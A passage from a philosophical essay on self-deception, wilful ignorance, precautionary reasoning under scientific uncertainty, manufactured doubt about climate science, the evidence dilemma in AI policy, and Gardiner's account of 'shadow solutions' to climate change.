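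Some of the best evidence that people in such groups sincerely believe what they say is how they invest their own money. Bénabou cites a study of the American housing bubble that found that mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business were more likely to buy a house at the peak than lawyers and financial analysts outside that business. Employees of the energy company Enron held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved out of it, though they could have at nearly any point.

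This fits poorly with the idea that people look harder when mistakes hurt them more. High stakes probably sharpen someone's judgement when she can act on what she learns, but they give her more to dread when her losses depend mainly on other people. Enron's employees could have sold their shares, though, so the model doesn't fully explain their behaviour either. In the example, the denial would end if the unsound project were three times as damaging, but Bénabou finds that worse news can also push realists into denial in groups whose members' fates are closely tied.

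Bénabou thinks collective delusion is most likely in ventures that combine a usually profitable new technology with a small chance of disaster, or that leave their members few ways out. He includes global warming among problems that individuals have little power to affect. His model fits dangers that threaten the people deciding, such as nuclear war, better than dangers they will pass on, because an official who expects later generations to bear the harm has less reason to fear for herself. Guilt might take the place of that fear, but his basic model does not include it.

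### Choosing not to know

Someone can also avoid a painful belief by never collecting the evidence. Wilful ignorance is choosing not to learn something that one suspects would oblige one to act. Suppose a chemical company's managers suspect that a solvent is poisoning its workers. If they decide against testing it, they are wilfully ignorant. If they test it and explain away a bad result, they are deceiving themselves. If they accept the result but hide it from others, they are keeping a secret.

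The philosopher Richard Holton distinguishes wilful ignorance from self-deception by what people know about themselves. A wilfully ignorant person could readily admit that she ignores certain facts because they would upset a belief she cherishes, whereas a self-deceiver would deny this and say she had weighed the evidence fairly.

Economists have studied this choice in the laboratory with a game that Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) introduced in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. Participants chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. Each option also paid another person either $1 or $5, but at first the participant could not see which. In some cases A paid the other person $1 and B paid them $5, so being fair cost the participant a dollar. In others A paid both people more. Participants could find out which case they were in for free by clicking a button.

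Forty-four percent of them chose without clicking. A thoroughly selfish person would do the same, having no reason to look before taking the $6. But a second group, who saw from the start that B would help the other person, behaved significantly more generously, which suggests that some of the first group wanted an excuse. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009), a comment on the original paper, confirmed the result in a double-blind version, which makes it less likely that participants were just worried about the experimenter's opinion.

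*Ignorance by choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variants of this game. About 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points. The gap between those figures suggests that many who avoided the information would have chosen selfishly anyway. A smaller but still substantial group seems to have been willing to be fair if informed, but to have chosen not to find out.

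The share of people who stay ignorant varies widely with the setting. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports rates from 16% to 73% across 14 published studies, in which 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant. In one experiment, ignorance became much rarer when participants had to choose actively whether to look, and rarer still when they saw the information unless they declined it. Grossman and Hua also warn that inattention may explain a sizeable share of what looks like avoidance.

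### From the laboratory to the ministry

These experiments show that ordinary people will sometimes avoid a free and relevant fact when only a dollar is at stake. They don't measure how often ministries or companies do so. Generalizing from them is difficult because people in the same country can seem candid in one setting and evasive in another, as in Norway. Grossman and Hua list Norwegian samples among those in which researchers found no effect. Yet Vu, in a summary of the planned meta-analysis, cites research by the sociologist Kari Norgaard on Norwegians who benefit from the oil industry and stay oblivious to its effects on the climate.

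An institution differs from a participant in an on-screen experiment in ways that can make self-deception either harder or easier. It may employ investigators, and journalists or auditors may ask what they found. But information usually costs money. An official who declines to commission a study can truthfully say that it would cost two million pounds, and an outsider will find it hard to tell thrift from avoidance. An organization can also stay ignorant without anyone choosing to, because its work is divided. The engineers may assume that the safety staff have read their memo, while the safety staff are waiting for a summary.

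Ignorance can spread too. In a second version of his model, Bénabou assumes that people dislike learning their fate early and can choose whether to look. When colleagues' ignorance increases the risk a person bears, she becomes more afraid of finding out and less willing to look.

The finding about defaults is perhaps the most useful one for institutions, though nobody should expect the same percentages outside the laboratory. If a ministry publishes risk assessments only when a minister asks, the minister can stay ignorant by doing nothing. Publishing them unless the minister formally objects would make staying ignorant a visible decision. The minister could still refuse to read them, but would find it harder to claim afterwards that nobody knew.

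### Who is to blame

Ignorance normally excuses people who had no reason to suspect anything. A doctor who gives a patient a contaminated drug is blameless if no reasonable check would have revealed the problem. Wilful ignorance is different because the person suspects something and decides not to check. The philosopher Elizabeth Linehan argues that people have a duty to examine the beliefs they act on, and that the duty grows with the harm those actions could do. A minister deciding about nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens would therefore have very little excuse for not examining theirs. In Universitas' *Interview with Professor Stephen M. Gardiner*, Gardiner compares such people to someone who hears that the building is on fire and refuses to go and look.

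Self-deceivers have a better defence. Neil Levy argues that if Mele is right, people usually don't notice what biases them, so they cannot control it and we should not presume they are responsible. Others reply that people often know in general where their wishes might mislead them and can take precautions. A minister may not notice that she favours the more optimistic of two forecasts, but she can ask someone with no stake in the matter to check both. That reply seems strong for institutions, which can set up such checks in advance. The defence is also weaker for someone who chose not to look, since she knew what she was avoiding.

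In practice, ignorance may protect people more than it should. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment by Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber in which ignorance could still shield people from blame. If voters and courts react the same way, officials have a reason to stay ignorant, whatever philosophers conclude about their guilt.

Dividing the work makes blame even harder to assign, and the philosopher Dale Jamieson fears that nobody will be to blame for the largest harms. He argues that our idea of responsibility developed in small societies with simple technology. It suits a case in which Jack steals Jill's bicycle, where the culprit, the victim and the loss are all close at hand, but not one in which Jack and many strangers, just by getting on with their lives, deprive future people in other countries of bicycles. Climate change resembles the second case, so Jamieson concludes that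 "the global environment may be destroyed, yet no one will be responsible". He thinks we would need new moral concepts to see what is wrong.

Gardiner agrees with Jamieson that responsibility is going unassigned but doubts that our concepts are at fault. He thinks most people would compare their emissions to throwing fireworks over the poor part of town, and would see at once that this is wrong. Jamieson also holds that anyone who truly grasps a moral reason is at least somewhat motivated to act on it, so widespread inaction suggests that people have failed to grasp it. Gardiner thinks they may grasp it but not care enough.

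His own explanation is that citizens delegate to governments the problems that individuals would handle badly. When governments handle them well, citizens can forget that the responsibility was ever theirs. If the institutions then fail, the duty returns to the citizens, and it seems strange and excessive because they are out of practice.

Suppose every police officer in upstate New York resigned and law and order collapsed in Albany. The city, the state and then the federal government should deal with it. If they all failed, Gardiner thinks other Americans would still have duties, mainly to make those institutions work or to set up new ones. They should also cooperate with good efforts to do so, and they should not profit from the chaos by sending in looters. They would hardly ever have a duty to patrol Albany with rifles themselves, since uncoordinated volunteers would do the job badly.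 By the same reasoning, a citizen's main duty about the climate is political, and changing personal habits is a much lower priority.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody would be responsible, but it leaves a practical difficulty. Albany had a police force, and everyone would notice within days that it had gone. But Gardiner himself suspects that an institutional gap is a vital part of the climate problem. If he is right, repairing existing institutions would not be enough, and citizens would have to build new ones without agreement on who should start. A neglected danger can also stay invisible for decades, and people who have delegated a problem have little reason to check on it. If they suspect that nobody is dealing with it and prefer not to ask, they are wilfully ignorant too.

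## When scientific uncertainty is a reason to wait, and when it is an excuse

Someone who does investigate a danger may find the evidence unclear and conclude that it is too early to act. The usual argument for delay runs as follows:

1. Nobody can be sure that the harm will happen.
2. Preventing it would be expensive.
3. We will know more in a few years.
4. So we should wait.

The argument for delay holds only if prevention will still be possible in a few years and not much more expensive. People who argue for delay seldom state this premise, though it is often the one most open to doubt.

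Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, accepts that uncertainty sometimes justifies inaction. People who act too soon may make matters worse, make sacrifices for nothing, or do more than their fair share. He claims that these reasons can lose their force when time is running out.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have a more exact version of the argument. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), by Robert Pindyck, starts from the observation that with most investments, a firm cannot get its money back but can delay spending it while it learns more about prices and costs. A company that builds a factory today gives up the chance to decide next year with better information. That chance has a value, called option value, so waiting can make sense even when a project's expected benefits exceed its cost.

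Suppose that preventing a disaster would cost 10 today. There is a 5% chance that the danger is real, and if it is, doing nothing would lose 1,000. The expected loss from doing nothing is 50, so spending 10 now is better than never acting. But suppose a few years of research would show whether the danger is real, and prevention would then cost 15. That money would be spent only if the danger were real, so waiting would cost 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 on average, which is 9.25 less than acting now.

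This is the best case for delay, and it assumes that only the spending is irreversible. The harm may be irreversible too. Let *q* be the probability that, if the danger is real, it will be too late to prevent it by the time the research is finished. The average cost of waiting is then:

0.05 × [(1 − *q*) × 15 + *q* × 1,000] = 0.75 + 49.25*q*

Waiting is better than acting now only if this is less than 10, so *q* must be below about 19%. The threshold depends heavily on how likely the danger is.

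| Chance that the danger is real | Waiting is better if *q* is below |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 100% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 4% |

A person who sincerely thinks the danger is very unlikely can reasonably favour delay, even if the opportunity to act will probably disappear. But someone who puts the danger at 20% can justify waiting only if they are almost certain they will still be able to act later.

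The research might also give the wrong answer. If it missed a real danger one time in five, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.05 × (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 1,000) = 10.6, which is more than the loss from acting now, even with no deadline. The prospect of knowing more therefore justifies waiting only if we expect to learn enough in time to act.

A temporary measure may also keep the choice open at a lower cost. If *q* is 30%, waiting costs about 15.5 on average. Suppose a measure such as a pause on building the most polluting plants cost 2 and cut *q* to 5%. The total would fall to about 5.2, less than the cost of either plain waiting or full action. Anyone who favours delay because of its option value should welcome such measures. If they oppose them, option value may not be their real reason for delay.

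The calculation also counts everyone's losses equally. If the people deciding expect to die before the loss of 15 or 1,000 occurs, they lose nothing by waiting, regardless of *q*. A generation that wanted to leave the problem to later generations would always choose to wait, and it could cite option value as its reason.

### Deadlines that nobody notices

In practice nobody knows what *q* is. Shue points out that the last opportunity to prevent a disaster can come decades or centuries before it, and may pass unnoticed. His example is the West Antarctic Ice Sheet. The glaciologist J. H. Mercer warned in 1978 that its loss might be the first disastrous result of burning fossil fuels. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, still considered a collapse unlikely in the twenty-first century. In 2014 researchers reported evidence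 that a collapse had already begun. Shue concludes that it is now unstoppable and will probably take two or three centuries.

He is more certain of this than some of his evidence warrants, since one of the papers he relies on describes a collapse as "potentially under way". Even the possibility is a problem for the argument for delay, because if he is right, the last chance to save the ice sheet passed while most politicians were still waiting for better information.

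Waiting can also raise the cost of acting. Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, notes that existing power plants and equipment made it hard for the United States to cut its emissions by 2008–12. Much of that equipment dated from after 1992, when the country pledged to stabilize emissions. A government that allowed equipment to be built during a delay can hardly cite the expense of replacing it as a reason for further delay.

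Gardiner observes that the social effects of cutting emissions look large and concrete, while those of carrying on look vague, so uncertainty favours carrying on. A coal miner can say what she would lose if her mine closed, but nobody can yet identify the people whose houses future storms will destroy.

Waiting for a full explanation may be unnecessary. Shue imagines a man who throws a punch only if someone implies that he is getting fat. You can avoid being hit without understanding his moods, as long as you don't mention his weight. Scientists don't know every combination of conditions that could melt an ice sheet or thaw the Siberian permafrost, but rising carbon dioxide appears to be necessary for all of them in the near future. If so, cutting emissions would reduce several dangers at once, including some whose timing nobody can predict. The argument is weaker for dangers that have no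 common cause, or whose common cause also brings large benefits.

### Acting without probabilities

The 5% in the example was invented. Economists speak of "risk" when they can estimate probabilities and "uncertainty" when they cannot. Gardiner points out that much of climate science already dealt with risk in this sense by 2001, when the IPCC put the probability of more hot days over nearly all land areas at 90–99%. Scientists had no reliable probabilities for abrupt changes, such as a shutdown of the Atlantic currents that warm northern Europe.

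Precautionary principles are meant for decisions made under scientific uncertainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under that version, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out incomplete certainty as an excuse for delay, but it does not determine which measures to take.

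Under a rule called maximin, we compare the worst result of each option and choose the option whose worst result is least bad. In the example, the worst result of acting now is a cost of 10, and the worst result of waiting is a loss of 1,000. Maximin therefore favours acting now even if *q* is one in a million, which is absurd if we know *q* is that small.

Gardiner accordingly limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, the first three of which he adapts from the philosopher John Rawls:

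- **Unknown likelihoods:** the people deciding have no probabilities, or good reason to doubt the ones they have.
- **Little to gain:** they care relatively little about what they could win by taking the gamble.
- **Unacceptable outcomes:** the options that maximin rejects could end in disaster.
- **Realistic threats:** the possible outcomes are credible.

Gardiner calls this the core precautionary principle and thinks climate change fits it. The condition about gains is the hardest to satisfy, since people care a good deal about cheap energy. He relies on estimates that stabilizing emissions would cost about 2% of world output. The economist Thomas Schelling calculated that a permanent 2% loss would delay the doubling of Americans' income per head from 2060 to 2062. That seems a small loss compared with a possible catastrophe, but this judgement depends on the 2% figure, and many people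 would care very much if the cost were 20%.

Under Shue's test, three conditions are together enough to require prompt action: the possible losses are massive, the costs of prevention are not excessive, and the likelihood of the harm passes a threshold. Meeting that threshold takes a well-understood mechanism that could cause the harm and evidence that the conditions for it are building up. A fear that all the oxygen on Earth will burst into flame fails the test because nobody knows of a mechanism that would do it. Whether a cost is excessive depends on what it would prevent and what else the money could do. In *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities*, Shue would not want climate spending to come at the expense of starving people, though he doubts that the two need to compete.

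Shue is right that an unknown probability is not the same as a small one. The lack of a test on a well is not evidence that the water is clean or that it is poisoned. Shue calls the threshold an "anti-paranoia requirement" because missing evidence is no proof of danger. Jeroen Hopster finds that scholars on all sides of the debate accept some such requirement.

The threshold for taking an uncertain danger seriously can be difficult to apply, because one strict enough to exclude fantasies may also exclude some real dangers until it is too late. In his earlier work, Shue left the most catastrophic climate dangers, including the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, out of his main argument to avoid alarmism. A few years later, he made the ice sheet his leading example of a missed opportunity.

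### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle defeats itself. If governments must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, they must also refrain whenever regulation carries such a risk, which it nearly always does. The principle would require a government to close nuclear reactors because they might melt down, and to keep them open because the coal plants that replaced them would pollute the air.

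The usual reply is that few people defend so strong a principle. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This seems right about Gardiner's and Shue's versions, neither of which applies to every small risk. But the reply does not help when either choice could end in catastrophe. Scattering particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might prevent a disaster or cause one, and maximin gives little guidance if we cannot say which disaster would be worse.

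Sunstein also says that the weak version is trivial, since everyone agrees that we need not wait for absolute proof. The philosopher Daniel Steel answers that it still rules out any decision method that would lead to inaction just because probabilities are missing. History also suggests that not everyone agrees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers to many cases in which people used the lack of conclusive proof to resist regulation, despite some existing evidence of harm.

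Another complaint is that precautionary principles are redundant. Greg Bognar gets the same recommendations as Gardiner by treating unknown outcomes as equally likely and choosing the option with the best average result. In the example, that means a 50% chance that the danger is real and, if it is, a 50% chance that waiting is fatal. The average loss from waiting is then about 254, compared with 10 for acting, so acting is clearly better. Critics reply that the 50% figures are invented and give the false impression that someone has measured the danger.

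Martin Peterson makes the most technical objection, arguing that any serious precautionary rule conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Defenders answered that his proof assumes information that people lack when they need precaution. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* weakens this defence by extending the proof to cases where probabilities are missing or values cannot be compared. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner more directly, arguing that a few practices from navigation capture our intuitions about precaution better than his single principle.

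These objections weaken precaution as a formula more than precaution as an attitude. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Lara Buchak bases precaution on risk-avoidance and shows how to give extra weight to the worst outcomes without ignoring the others. Missing probabilities alone do not justify waiting, and anyone who treats them as if they did still needs to give an argument about costs and deadlines.

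### Sincere doubt and manufactured doubt

Doubt is manufactured when people spread it for its effect on others rather than because the evidence supports it. The American political strategist Frank Luntz described this method in advice to Republicans that became public in 2003. He wrote that if voters came to believe the science was settled, their views on global warming would change, so politicians should "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". This reasoning explains why doubt was useful without showing that it was justified.

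Journalists and researchers have uncovered many of the oil company ExxonMobil's internal documents, so outsiders can do something rarely possible and compare what an organization told the public with what its own experts told its managers. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by the company's scientists. They found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003 and compared them with the temperatures later observed.

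| Measure | ExxonMobil's scientists | Independent scientists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average projected warming per decade | 0.20 ± 0.04°C | 0.19 ± 0.03°C |
| Average skill score | 67% | 69% |
| Uncertainty in the projected warming | ±21% | ±16% |

A skill score of 100% means perfect agreement with later temperatures, and zero means the projection did no better than assuming no warming. The models that the company's scientists built or ran themselves scored 72–75% on average. Ten of the 16 projections were statistically consistent with the warming that followed, four were too low, and two were too high. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on how one counts and compares them.

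The uncertainty figure is more revealing than the accuracy. An executive in 1982 could not have known that the forecast would turn out right, but she could see that her scientists' range of error did not include zero. In public, the company described much greater uncertainty. A 1988 internal memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people did not yet understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were not good enough. A 1982 projection had put the difference at 1.3°C.

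Supran and colleagues also found that the company's scientists expected human-caused warming to become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect. Nine years later, ExxonMobil was still saying that scientific uncertainties limited its ability to judge the human role.

Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against fossil fuel companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell shares in those companies, so they are not neutral. But others can check their numbers, and the public statements are on record. The study is strong evidence that the company's statements contradicted its own science, but weaker evidence of what any one executive believed. Raymond might have distrusted his scientists or persuaded himself that they were wrong. He could not easily claim ignorance, because some of the projections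 came from company briefings that circulated widely among managers.

Most cases have no leaked archive, so a double standard is often the best evidence that uncertainty is being used as an excuse. Gardiner notes that some sceptics make severe demands of climate models but trust economic models that forecast the cost of climate policy over many decades. He also notes that opponents of emissions cuts often reject even energy savings that would pay for themselves. Those savings would be worthwhile even if the climate were perfectly safe, so uncertainty about the climate gives no reason to reject them. This is a more serious fault than paying selective attention to real difficulties.

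Manufactured doubt can still produce sincere doubters. A voter who has read for twenty years that scientists disagree may honestly think that they do.

### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

The argument over AI is similar, but there is less agreement about the science. The International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

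In the earlier example, waiting is attractive because the 10 might be wasted, but it is dangerous because *q* might be large. The first edition of the report, from 2025, mentioned two ways to ease this dilemma. Governments and companies can agree in advance on measures that take effect if certain evidence appears, which shortens the time between learning and acting. They can also require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, which changes who bears the consequences of not knowing.

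*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) questions the premise that we will know more if we simply wait. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and can choose what to disclose. Familiar, measurable harms are also easier to study than unprecedented ones. Governments that demand a high standard of proof before regulating will therefore tend to neglect some kinds of risk, even if the demand is sincere.

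Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell compare such demands with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry's in the 1980s. The comparison shows that people can abuse calls for evidence, but not that those who make them about AI are doing so. The evidence that AI could cause a global catastrophe is also more disputed than the evidence that smoking causes cancer was in 1965. Their proposal does not depend on the comparison. They think the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence, and list 15 goals for it, such as registering powerful models, reporting incidents and protecting whistle-blowers. An honest sceptic should welcome most of these, because they would help to show whether the fears were unfounded.

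The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptics of this kind. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a forecast of human extinction. The first is to look at how often similar events have happened, but there have been none. The second is to derive the forecast from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but there is no such theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, and they do not think a government should restrict people's freedom based on experts' guesses.

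Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) predicts that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations adopt new technology slowly even when inventors improve it fast. This would leave time to notice problems and correct them. They also think drastic precautions could do harm. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies, for example, would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, and they treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

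This challenges the assumption that money is the only downside of acting early, but it is not an argument for doing nothing. Suppose that spending the 10 also creates a 1% chance of a different disaster that would also lose 1,000. The expected loss from acting now is then 20, and waiting is better as long as *q* is below about 39%, rather than 19%.

Unreliable probabilities alone do not justify waiting, though, because they are also the first of Gardiner's conditions for precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor also have to rely on their claims that early restrictions would have serious drawbacks and that there will be time to adapt. The first claim is plausible for a ban on powerful open models but much less so for incident reports, which they also support. The second claim is more important, and slow adoption supports it only for dangers that depend on adoption. A hospital may take ten years to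 trust an AI system with its patients, but a criminal can use one to help with a cyberattack before hospitals adopt it.

Gardiner's condition about gains is also harder to meet for AI than for climate change, given the medical advances that Bostrom's calculation assumes. Shue requires the mechanism of harm to be well understood. Experts broadly understand how an AI system could help someone break into a computer network, but they disagree about how one might escape human control, so his test supports prompt action more clearly against the first danger than against the second. For loss of control, the case for measures that produce evidence or keep options open is stronger than the case for a permanent ban, and an official who also rejects those measures cannot give uncertainty as the reason.

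## What a shadow solution is, and what it is not

A government that no longer has reasons to wait may still do only what suits it. Gardiner (2013) describes the results as processes, proposals and agreements that "pay lip service to wider ideals" but deliver little of substance. By 2026, Gardiner had shifted the emphasis, describing a shadow solution as a proposal that fails to respond to the real problem and instead addresses the much more limited concerns of people with power over policy.

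The 2013 description and the 2026 definition differ on large programmes. Suppose a rich country spends heavily on sea walls that will last forty years, cuts no emissions, and announces that it has saved its coast for future generations. The programme is substantial, so the 2013 description doesn't fit. The 2026 definition does, because the walls protect people now alive but leave their grandchildren with a higher sea and failing walls. The later version seems better, since Gardiner's complaint is mainly about whose problem a policy solves.

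It amounts to three conditions:

1. The people who make the policy claim that it responds to a grave problem, one whose victims include people with no say in the decision.
2. The policy falls well short of meeting that problem, and its content fits the narrower concerns of those who decided on it.
3. They present it to the public as a solution to the larger problem, or let the public think so.

A town that builds the same walls but says they are for its present residents fails the first condition. It may be treating their grandchildren badly, but it doesn't claim to be protecting them. A treaty drafted so badly that it helps nobody, including the governments that signed it, is a blunder and fails the second. A minister who announces a small carbon tax and says it is a tenth of what the country needs fails the third.

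"Well short" is vague, and Gardiner puts the burden of proof on a policy's defenders. They must show progress substantial enough, and sufficiently of the right kind, that calling the policy a shadow solution is no longer plausible. Someone who does not already accept Gardiner's account of why governments act might also want evidence that the policy is a shadow solution.

### Does anyone have to mean it?

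Some of Gardiner's wording suggests deliberate deceit. He classes shadow solutions as a form of pandering, and describes leaders who claim to protect the future while working out how to favour themselves. Elsewhere, his account doesn't require an intent to deceive. He mentions the view that international institutions are largely a front for partial interests "in effect even if not in intent". He also cites Elisa Morgera, the United Nations special rapporteur on climate change, who partly blames weak climate talks on negotiators who sincerely believe in gradual change.

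Sincere people could produce a shadow solution through vetoes alone. Suppose fifty governments send delegates to a conference with strong proposals, and any government can strike out a clause. Each government strikes out whatever would hurt it most before its next election. The remaining text suits all fifty governments, although no delegate planned it, and the delegates may sincerely call it historic.

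Expert panels also bargain. Daniel Sarewitz served on a geoengineering panel for the Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank, and later wrote that he had conceded some points to win others he cared about more. In his account, the panel settled disagreements by finding a political balance, which may differ from the right answer. Gardiner withdrew from the same report, mainly because it proposed to leave international decisions to a small group of well-resourced countries.

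A shadow solution doesn't require an intention to deceive, but the deciders' interests must help explain why the policy is weak. Otherwise, the second condition would cover any inadequate policy that is convenient for someone, which is nearly all of them.

### Three versions of the same problem

Gardiner distinguishes three versions of the conflict between countries, depending on whom their governments serve. Under stewardship, each government protects all its citizens indefinitely into the future. Under current-generation bias, it looks after its present citizens, perhaps mainly the older and more powerful ones, and considers only their lifetimes. Under elite bias, political and economic leaders look after themselves and think about the next few elections or business cycles.

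The best agreement under one version can be a poor one under another. Suppose governments can choose one of three measures. Suppose also that an elite looks ten years ahead and a generation looks forty years ahead. The figures in brackets are net of cost.

| Measure | Cost | Returns within 10 years | Returns within 40 years | Returns in all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small | 1 | 2 (+1) | 4 (+3) | 6 (+5) |
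| Medium | 5 | 3 (−2) | 9 (+4) | 20 (+15) |
| Strong | 20 | 4 (−16) | 15 (−5) | 100 (+80) |

The elite prefers the small measure, the generation prefers the medium one, and only a steward would choose the strong one.

The medium measure is a real agreement. It costs five times as much as the small one, and countries may have had to overcome a strong temptation to cheat to reach it. It also gives up 65 of the 80 the strong measure would have gained. It might still be worth having, especially if it made the strong measure easier to adopt later.

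A leader can usually present the numbers in a flattering way. The small measure returns 6 for every unit spent and the strong one returns 5, so a leader could truthfully call the small measure the best value for money.

A generation would not have to be very altruistic to do better. If it gave returns after the first forty years an eighth of the weight it gave its own, the strong measure would score 5.6 and the medium one 5.4. On these figures, a generation that chooses the medium measure values later people's gains at less than about 12% of its own. Real policies don't come with such figures, and an honest steward might doubt that the strong measure would return 100.

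The three versions can also call for different kinds of action. Gardiner expects a policy biased towards older people to favour forty-year adaptation plans, military spending and methods of cooling the planet quickly, which could all help those people within their lifetimes. Emissions cuts would get less support because much of their benefit comes later.

Even under stewardship in Gardiner's sense, each government protects only its own citizens. A treaty among rich countries that were perfect stewards could therefore leave poorer countries exposed. It would then fail the wider stewardship standard, which requires a policy to protect present and future people alike.

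### Are countries stuck hunting hare?

The philosophers Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler have a more charitable explanation for weak cooperation, which Gardiner discusses in his reply to them. It relies on a game called the stag hunt. Each hunter can catch a hare alone, but it takes the whole party to catch a stag, which is worth more. Once everyone is hunting the same animal, nobody has a reason to switch, even if that animal is the hare, because anyone who hunts stag alone catches nothing.

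Smead and Sandler think countries may be in a stag hunt and stuck hunting hare. On this view, they would prefer strong cooperation and would stick to it once it was established, but they cannot find a way to begin. A weak treaty would then be a symptom of mistrust, and countries would need assurance of one another's cooperation more than better motives.

Gardiner replies that this depends on whose interests governments pursue. If they favour the present generation, weak action may already be their stag, because it is the shadow solution they like best. In the table, no assurance would persuade an elite with a ten-year horizon to adopt the strong measure, which would leave it 16 worse off over that time. If governments are good stewards, it is odd to call the present course a hare, because a hare is an acceptable outcome and continuing with high emissions risks catastrophe. Good stewardship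 might also turn the stag hunt, like the prisoner's dilemma, into a harmony game, in which everyone does best to cooperate anyway.

Gardiner allows that the stag hunt might become a good model once institutions protect future people, but he thinks it is too early to say, since those institutions would change the game. He suggests modeling the bargaining over shadow solutions as a "battle of the sexes", a game in which both players want an agreement but prefer different ones.

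The first half of his reply assumes the disputed bias. He supports it with the history of weak climate agreements, but a stag hunt could also produce that history. Kopec (2016) raises a related doubt in *Game Theory and the Self-Fulfilling Climate Tragedy*, suggesting that the usual "tragedy of the commons" model may predict failure well partly because it is self-fulfilling. Negotiators who expect everyone else to cheat have little reason to offer much.

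Gardiner and his critics could both be partly right. Suppose two countries have forty-year horizons. The medium measure gives each country 4 if both adopt it, but a country that adopts it alone ends up with −2. The small measure gives each country 3 whatever the other does. A country should then adopt the medium measure only if it is more than five-sixths sure that the other will too, so mistrust could keep both at 3. A treaty that built trust would solve this stag hunt, but it would take the countries only as far as the medium measure, which is a better shadow solution. They still wouldn't adopt the strong measure, because it would leave each of them with a net loss of 5 over forty years.

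### Why shadow solutions should grow stronger

Early shadow solutions to climate change mostly took the form of doing very little. Gardiner expects them to become more ambitious, and illustrated this in 2011 with a simple model of four generations of rich and powerful people over five periods of twenty years. Two generations share power at a time, and the first three periods go as follows:

| Period | Who decides | What they want | Expected result |
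|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2009 | First and second generations | One resists action, and the other accepts only emissions cuts that bring other benefits anyway | Very weak action |
| 2010–2029 | Second and third | One resists cuts, and the other accepts somewhat more; both favour modest research on geoengineering | Better, but still modest |
| 2030–2049 | Third and fourth | One resists cuts, and the other supports substantial ones; both want much more adaptation, military spending and geoengineering research | Larger cuts, but most of the effort goes elsewhere |

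As the harm gets closer, decision-makers have more to lose in their own lifetimes. They are also getting older, and the benefits of emissions cuts arrive slowly. A group that supports deep cuts at 40 has less to gain from them at 65, and more to gain from measures that work quickly. This would explain why, in the third period, even the group that supports substantial cuts wants smaller cuts than it did before it came to power.

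Nearer harm can make selfish people do more. Suppose, in the earlier table, that the damage the medium measure prevents would come sooner, so the measure returns 7 instead of 3 within ten years. The elite now gains 2 from the medium measure and only 1 from the small one, so it adopts the medium measure. Its spending rises from 1 to 5, although its concern for later people hasn't changed.

Progress of this kind can give a misleading impression of growing concern for the future. People can admit that they did badly in the past and take comfort in doing better. Gardiner dismisses the reply that governments have done something about the climate, because his theory predicts that they would. He compares existing policies with those that would protect older decision-makers, especially the elite, while keeping up an appearance of progress.

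The model is weaker as a forecast than this may suggest. Its first period ended before Gardiner published it, and its third has not begun. For the second, it predicts improved but modest action, which sincere governments with reluctant voters, or cheaper solar panels, could also produce. Its predictions about who supports which policies are more distinctive. If a generation's support for emissions cuts fell as it aged and took power, while its support for quick protection rose, that would fit Gardiner's account much better than a general rise in spending would, though any single policy would still be hard to test.

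### Arming the future

In 2013 Gardiner predicted that as conditions got worse, the present generation would call for a quick technological fix, such as geoengineering, to hold off the worst effects until after its lifetime. It might also claim the moral high ground by presenting the fix as a necessary evil.

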